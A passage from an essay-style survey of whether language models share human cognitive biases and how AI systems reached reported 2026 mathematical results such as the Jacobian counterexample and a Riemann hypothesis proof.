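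Some of the right answers were also misleading, because the models could reach them without solving the problem. Two of the smaller models answered 15 per cent of the questions correctly, but all except one of their correct answers were on a single type of problem. For example, if two machines make two widgets in two minutes, how long do five machines take to make five widgets? The answer is two minutes, and the tempting answer is five. These models tended to repeat whichever number appeared most often in the question, which happens to give the right answer here. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes also gets the right answer by an invalid method.

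Unlike some other studies, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) reports that most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistakes most often of the models tested, but in only 21.7 per cent of its answers.

### Which biases remain in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six well-known biases. The questions put the model in the position of a manager. To test for anchoring, for instance, one version might ask what share of a budget to spend on something. The other would first ask whether the manager intends to spend more than 74 per cent. Each model answered both versions ten times by choosing from *n* numbered options, and Kraishan calculated

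score = (average option with the extra detail − average option without it) / (*n* − 1)

The sign is adjusted so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If there are 11 options and mentioning 74 per cent moves the average from option 5 to option 6.6, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just heard | +0.16 |
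| Framing | Take different risks when the same options sound like gains or losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation | Persist with a failing plan because they have invested in it | −0.07 |
| Availability | Judge things that come to mind easily to be more common or likely | −0.04 |

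Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and this held in all seven models. Framing was reliably reversed. The other negative scores are less certain because there were only five scenarios for each bias, and results varied widely across the loss-aversion scenarios. A reversed score isn't always a mistake. Kraishan notes that someone who chose the option with the best average outcome would also score negative for loss aversion.

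Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of these biases. Claude's reasoning averaged from zero to about 620 tokens, and its answers were no less biased when it reasoned longest. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, which could be chance. Written reasoning may help more with the problem about bats because a model can check that doubling the number on day 59 fills the cave on day 60, while no similar check would show that a budget is too close to 74 per cent.

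Kraishan didn't give the scenarios to people, so we can't tell whether the models anchor as strongly as we do. The results also depend on the test. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did show the availability bias on questions about how common certain words are. In the best-known question of this kind, people say more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words beginning with K are easier to think of. Confirmation bias appeared only when ChatGPT answered in Russian. In every other case the models were more accurate than people.

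A person and a language model could give the same wrong answer about the letter K for different reasons. People find it hard to search their memory for words by third letter. A language model receives tokens rather than separate letters, so it might have trouble telling which letter comes third.

### Copied mistakes and shared causes

A language model could show a human bias because it has learned to imitate biased text, or because it processes information in a way that leads to the same mistake. Imitation is an obvious possibility because models tend to reproduce the most frequent language patterns in their training data, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

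Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training the biases come from. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, which means training them further on examples of instructions and good responses. They did this once with each model's own set of examples and once with the other model's set, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples.

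This could reflect imitation, since models read most of their human text in pretraining, or the ways of processing information that a model also develops during pretraining. The two models also differed in design as well as in the text they had learned from. A better test would be to pretrain the same design twice, once on ordinary text and once on text without examples of a particular bias, but that would be expensive, and finding every example would be hard.

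Testing a model on new questions doesn't rule out imitation either. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) trained small networks to predict how people answer syllogisms. For instance, "all artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists" don't imply that some artists are chemists, though it is tempting to conclude that they do. One network had a very small path for intuition and a larger one for deliberation. On syllogisms left out of training, the deliberation path's predictions correlated at 0.82 with people's answers, compared with 0.73 for the intuition path and 0.71 for an ordinary network. The advantage over the ordinary network wasn't statistically significant, and the deliberation path had nearly three times as many weights as the intuition path, so this is little evidence that people have two such paths. But after learning from people's answers, including the wrong ones, the networks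 could predict mistakes on syllogisms they hadn't seen. A language model could likewise pick up a bias from human text and apply it to a question that nobody has asked before.

The clearest evidence of a shared cause therefore comes from networks that never learn from human text or answers. The networks that sorted bugs were trained only on the bugs and the right labels, yet they applied the rule to the exceptions just as people did. They can't have copied this mistake from people, so it must have come from the task and the way they learned. The same is true of the limited network that learned to decide using a single feature.

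Nobody has comparable evidence about anchoring in language models. Models could anchor because they imitate people, or because anchoring is a sensible habit that people and models learn separately. Numbers in questions are often informative. If someone asks whether you plan to spend more than 74 per cent of a budget, 74 per cent is probably a realistic figure. A learner that keeps its estimates close to such numbers will usually do well, but it will go wrong when the number is arbitrary.

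## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Researchers can ask a hundred people and a hundred small networks to sort the same bugs, but they can't run that kind of experiment on the Riemann hypothesis. In research mathematics, where a sense of which approaches are promising matters most, the evidence is mainly finished proofs and experts' opinions of the methods. A finished proof shows that a system found one path through an enormous search tree, but not how many other paths it tried or why it gave them up.

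### A route that experts had passed over

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, and so do the primes. In 1966, Paul Erdős posed a problem about such sets that is now number 1196 in the list of his problems. In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it.

Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT worked with the problem in its original form, though the mathematician Terence Tao noticed that its proof implicitly connects whole numbers with probability. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared ChatGPT's approach to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

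If Lichtman is right, the experts had ruled out a good approach. Translating into probability had presumably worked on similar problems, so they tried it again. ChatGPT had probably learned from papers that follow the same convention, yet it took a more direct route. We can't tell from the proof whether it recognised that route as promising or tried many routes. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto routinely had ChatGPT check its own solutions for errors and try again until it called the proof correct.

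### The Jacobian counterexample

Suppose a rule moves every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new place, with each new coordinate given by a polynomial. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it scales volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can undo the rule locally, because points that are close together never land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question from 1939, was that you can then undo the rule everywhere with another polynomial rule.

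On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude. The new coordinates are

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so where a point lands doesn't always determine where it started.

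In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao considers it highly unlikely that a computer could have found the counterexample by brute force. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰ rules to try, a number with 172 digits.

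Rafi and Schneier (2026) suggest in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that the AI combined learned intuition with extensive search. This is compatible with Tao's argument, which rules out blind search but not search among rules with a suitable structure.

In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, rebuilt the counterexample by hand. His derivation shows how much a few good choices can narrow the search. For the third polynomial he chose *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, which he considered the simplest natural extension of the well-known example *x* + *x*²*y*. He let *z* appear only to the first power in the other two polynomials, and kept making the simplest choice at each step. This left three unknown numbers, which the remaining equations determined. The result was Alpöge's rule with the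 coordinates rescaled.

Van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and had seen that Alpöge's third polynomial could be factorised, but he still thought at first that it was too much to hope that *x* + *x*²*y* itself could be part of a counterexample. It can, so even an expert's judgement of how promising an idea was turned out to be too pessimistic in this case.

Mathematicians also found an idea behind the formulas. In Tao's version, you multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one, so you can't recover the pair from the cubic alone. But if you know roughly what the pair was, you can recover it exactly, because you can tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample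 must be. The hard part is to restrict the pairs to a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that this is possible, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who also used AI and posted it within a day. Mathematicians soon had infinite families of counterexamples, and examples in every dimension above two, as Gao (2026) describes in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. But van den Essen found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge and Claude had arrived at theirs. Claude may have used geometry like Jiang's, algebra like van den Essen's, or neither.

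### A strange code for the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if you accept a poor approximation (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). For example, suppose you have to set many clocks, and each rule specifies how many hours ahead of another clock a certain clock should be. If you can obey all the rules at once, the problem is easy, because you can set one clock and work out the others from it. But if the best possible settings obey only 99 per cent of the rules, and the clocks have enough hours, the conjecture implies that it can be extremely hard to find settings that obey even 1 per cent.

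OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October. That night Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, texted her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published some of them. Proofs in this area typically use a code that represents each possible value, such as the time on a clock, as a long string of bits that a checker can test by reading only a few of them. Moshkovitz wrote that instead of the familiar long code or short code, the AI proof used a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness".

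Moshkovitz knew what people had already tried, so this is the best testimony so far that an AI system has come up with something no person would have. But she was giving her first impressions of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She also thought a different code, which she considered natural, might give a proof. If so, the AI system may have found a workable construction where a person with better judgement would have looked for a simpler one.

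A confusing paper can also make an ordinary idea look alien. OpenAI released 722 papers about its 372 problems, and many readers found them hard to follow. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) suggests that they may seem hard by comparison, because people often refine their reasoning before publishing it. A mathematician's first notes might also look bizarre to a colleague.

### The Riemann hypothesis

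The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each number *x* above 1 has a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of how far we count. That square root is 1,000 for a count up to a million.

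Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and released 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. He first said that a written version would take over 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke and gave the length as 60,000. He also said most of it was probably unnecessary.

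Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to understand the proof. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that Alpöge's short summary read as if an insane person had written it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. The two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so a person's proof was good evidence of insight. We can't assume the same of a machine's proof, because a system might in principle produce one without any idea that a person could use. But the fact that Claude's proof is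 unreadable isn't good evidence that Claude thinks in an alien way, because nobody has tried to make the proof short or clear.

Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is the best evidence of how he and Claude worked. The proof grew out of Stepanov's argument about a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, called function fields. That argument relies on multiplicity, where a function is zero several times over at the same point, as *x*² is at 0. This is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge decided that he and Claude should combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he guided the work to the right analogous setting. This led them to consider chains of operations called theta lifts. Claude then suggested using a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*, so a sum up to a million would have a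 chain of about 1,000.

If this account is accurate, Claude made an important choice about a half-finished argument, and a sense of which arguments are promising helps with such choices. But the account comes only from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and he had already chosen the general direction. Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide.

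In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador says he thinks Claude's approach looks like the brute force that the chess program Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had a program sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for any of the other proofs, three of which were by people.

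This supports the view that AI proofs range widely. It doesn't support the comparison with Deep Blue, because a map of the finished proof can't show how many arguments Claude tried and rejected. The Riemann proof is also extremely long, and unnecessary detours could have taken it through more fields. Zador points out that he isn't a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic.

### How AI accounts differ from human papers

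Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers about the same problems. Ding matched each AI account with up to five human papers of similar length, which gave 31 comparisons. Statistical models then scored the texts on six measures. To measure how strongly a text focuses on solving its problem, for example, Ding used a model that had learned to distinguish papers that prove theorems from reviews. For each problem, the difference is

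(average AI score − average human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

Ding averaged these differences over the 11 problems:

| What the text emphasises | AI minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Explaining a reusable method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
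| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |

The AI accounts emphasized having solved the problem and connecting fields more than the human papers did, and covered methods, limits and next steps less. The two groups did not clearly differ in generality.

Ding says that the study compares written accounts and does not show how anyone privately thought. A mathematician may find a proof by combining distant fields, then write it up using only one. The difference in further questions could also arise because a company announcing a result has less reason than a mathematician to suggest what others should work on.

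The sample is also uneven. Thirty-five of the 58 human papers are about two problems in fluid mechanics, and five problems have only one human paper each. It isn't clear how Ding calculated a standard deviation for those five. The main comparison used structured summaries of the AI research. When Ding used complete AI texts, which were available for five problems, all six differences kept the same direction. But the difference in emphasis on resolving the problem shrank from 1.01 to 0.05, and only the interval for generality excluded zero.

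Even a complete account may be unreliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held. If a written argument contains mistakes that its producers missed, we should be careful about inferring from it how the system found the result.

### Recombination and volume

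In August, Rafi and Schneier divided the AI results so far into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others applied known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. They concluded that AI systems were very good at searching and recombining existing ideas, but weak at building new theories.

The unit-distance problem is an example. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew an arrangement that gave slightly more than *n* pairs, and most mathematicians tried to prove that nothing could do much better. In May, an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to find a better one. Rafi and Schneier think experts in that field would probably have succeeded too, but had no reason to look for a counterexample to this conjecture. Gowers made a similar point in July. Quanta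 Magazine quotes him as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

If recombination is the explanation, the amount of judgement required depends on how many techniques a proof combines. Suppose there are 1,000 known techniques, and a model needs an hour to test whether a combination works. A company running 10,000 copies of the model could test all 499,500 pairs in about two days. It would need almost two years to test the 166 million combinations of three, and about 94,000 years to test all combinations of five. Exhaustive testing could therefore produce a proof that combines two or three known techniques, but to produce one that combines many, the system must have some way of choosing which combinations to try.

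Recombination is therefore compatible with having heuristics. Rafi and Schneier accept this and describe choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection as forms of creativity.

The Unique Games proof is harder to explain as recombination, because it isn't a counterexample and, according to Moshkovitz, its central construction is new. But a new construction is much less than a new theory. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports. Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the Riemann proof also needed no new kind of mathematics, though most of it remains unread.

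Lichtman describes ChatGPT's route to Erdős problem 1196 as a direct one that experts had neglected, while Moshkovitz describes the code in the Unique Games proof as so complicated that people might never have built it. Mathematicians tend to distrust complicated constructions, partly because they have to keep an argument in mind to work with it. A system with a much larger working memory has less reason to avoid them. It could judge which ideas are promising in the same way a mathematician does but pursue messier ones, so a proof that looks alien doesn't necessarily come from an alien kind of intuition.

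### Surprising but natural with hindsight

Gowers wants to see an AI proof that is as surprising as the solution of the cap-set problem and seems natural with hindsight. He wrote this in August, after the solution of Erdős problem 1196, the unit-distance result and the Jacobian counterexample, so he evidently didn't think any of them met that standard. The Jacobian counterexample probably comes closest. Almost nobody expected it, it has a fairly natural explanation, and a burst of further work followed. But it is a single example rather than a long argument, and part of Tao's explanation depends on what he calls a miracle.

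The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was surprising. Zador recalls Tao saying in October that something beyond current AI was needed, and predicting further progress around 2050. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts. Alpöge's description of Claude's suggestion sounds much like Gowers's test. He thought a chain of length √*X* would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then asked, "And yet, what else could it be?" But other experts would have to understand the argument before they could agree that it is natural.

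Another candidate is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The theorem is that no method that only adds and multiplies can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

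*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two AI proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. Mathematicians had developed an elaborate programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to attack a closely related question, but the AI proofs are more direct. They first compress a calculation in a highly non-trivial way, then use diagonalisation, the method described earlier for finding a decimal that is missing from a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book".

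An unexpected argument that ends in a familiar trick might seem natural with hindsight. Aaronson also thought the two companies' proofs used similar techniques. If the systems found these techniques independently, luck is a less likely explanation. But he said he understood only a little of the proofs so far, and both systems could have built on the same earlier work.

Experts have already made some AI ideas easier to understand. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the argument. If experts can do the same for the Unique Games proof, we will know better whether the strange code was necessary.

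### The race for elliptic curves

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*. Number theorists look for its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions or whole numbers. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point on *y*² = *x*³ − 2, because 5² = 3³ − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), which is also rational, and you can find more points by drawing more lines. The rank is roughly how many independent starting points you need to reach all the others, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

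Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that people took more than 18 years to get from a curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29, found in 2024. In 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mathstodon that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back by 17 October with a curve of rank at least 32.

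Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) explains that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from 29 to 32 with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The systems were very good at searching with a known method, but that doesn't show whether they could have come up with it themselves. A longer list of record curves also can't show that the rank has no limit, so settling that question needs a different idea.

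Other mathematicians have found limits in everyday use. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) wrote in August that, despite their famous successes, models have a low success rate on problems that people have good reason to think are hard. He also found that models had trouble with open-ended questions, such as finding a good formula. In one case, a model gave him a four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or wrong justifications. He tried to repair them for several days, then found a better argument himself. This fits Gowers's complaint about approaches that only sound promising, though Pixton was describing the models available in August.

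### What the published results leave out

The companies have published many proofs, but not full records of the searches that produced them. OpenAI's 372 results would represent a success rate of 93 per cent if it had tried 400 problems, but less than 1 per cent if it had tried 40,000. We would also need to know how much computing power each success took. A model that finds a proof on its tenth attempt probably chooses its ideas well, but one that needs ten million might not. We have no such record for people either. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Castelvecchi that we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at mathematics.

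The amount of human guidance also varies. Price had no mathematical training, while Alpöge is an expert who chose the direction of the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt for their elliptic curves, but both knew the subject well. Their version of Claude also isn't available to the public. Even choosing a problem can be guidance, because an expert may have a good idea of which problems are likely to be solvable.

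*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on Erdős's problems, gives some idea of how often people contribute. In the records it examined, people and AI had collaborated significantly on 116 problems. On 57 others, AI had worked without significant human help, and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. Another 37 cases built on already known literature. In 24 more, people found comparable work only afterwards, so the model may have been reproducing an argument from its training data.
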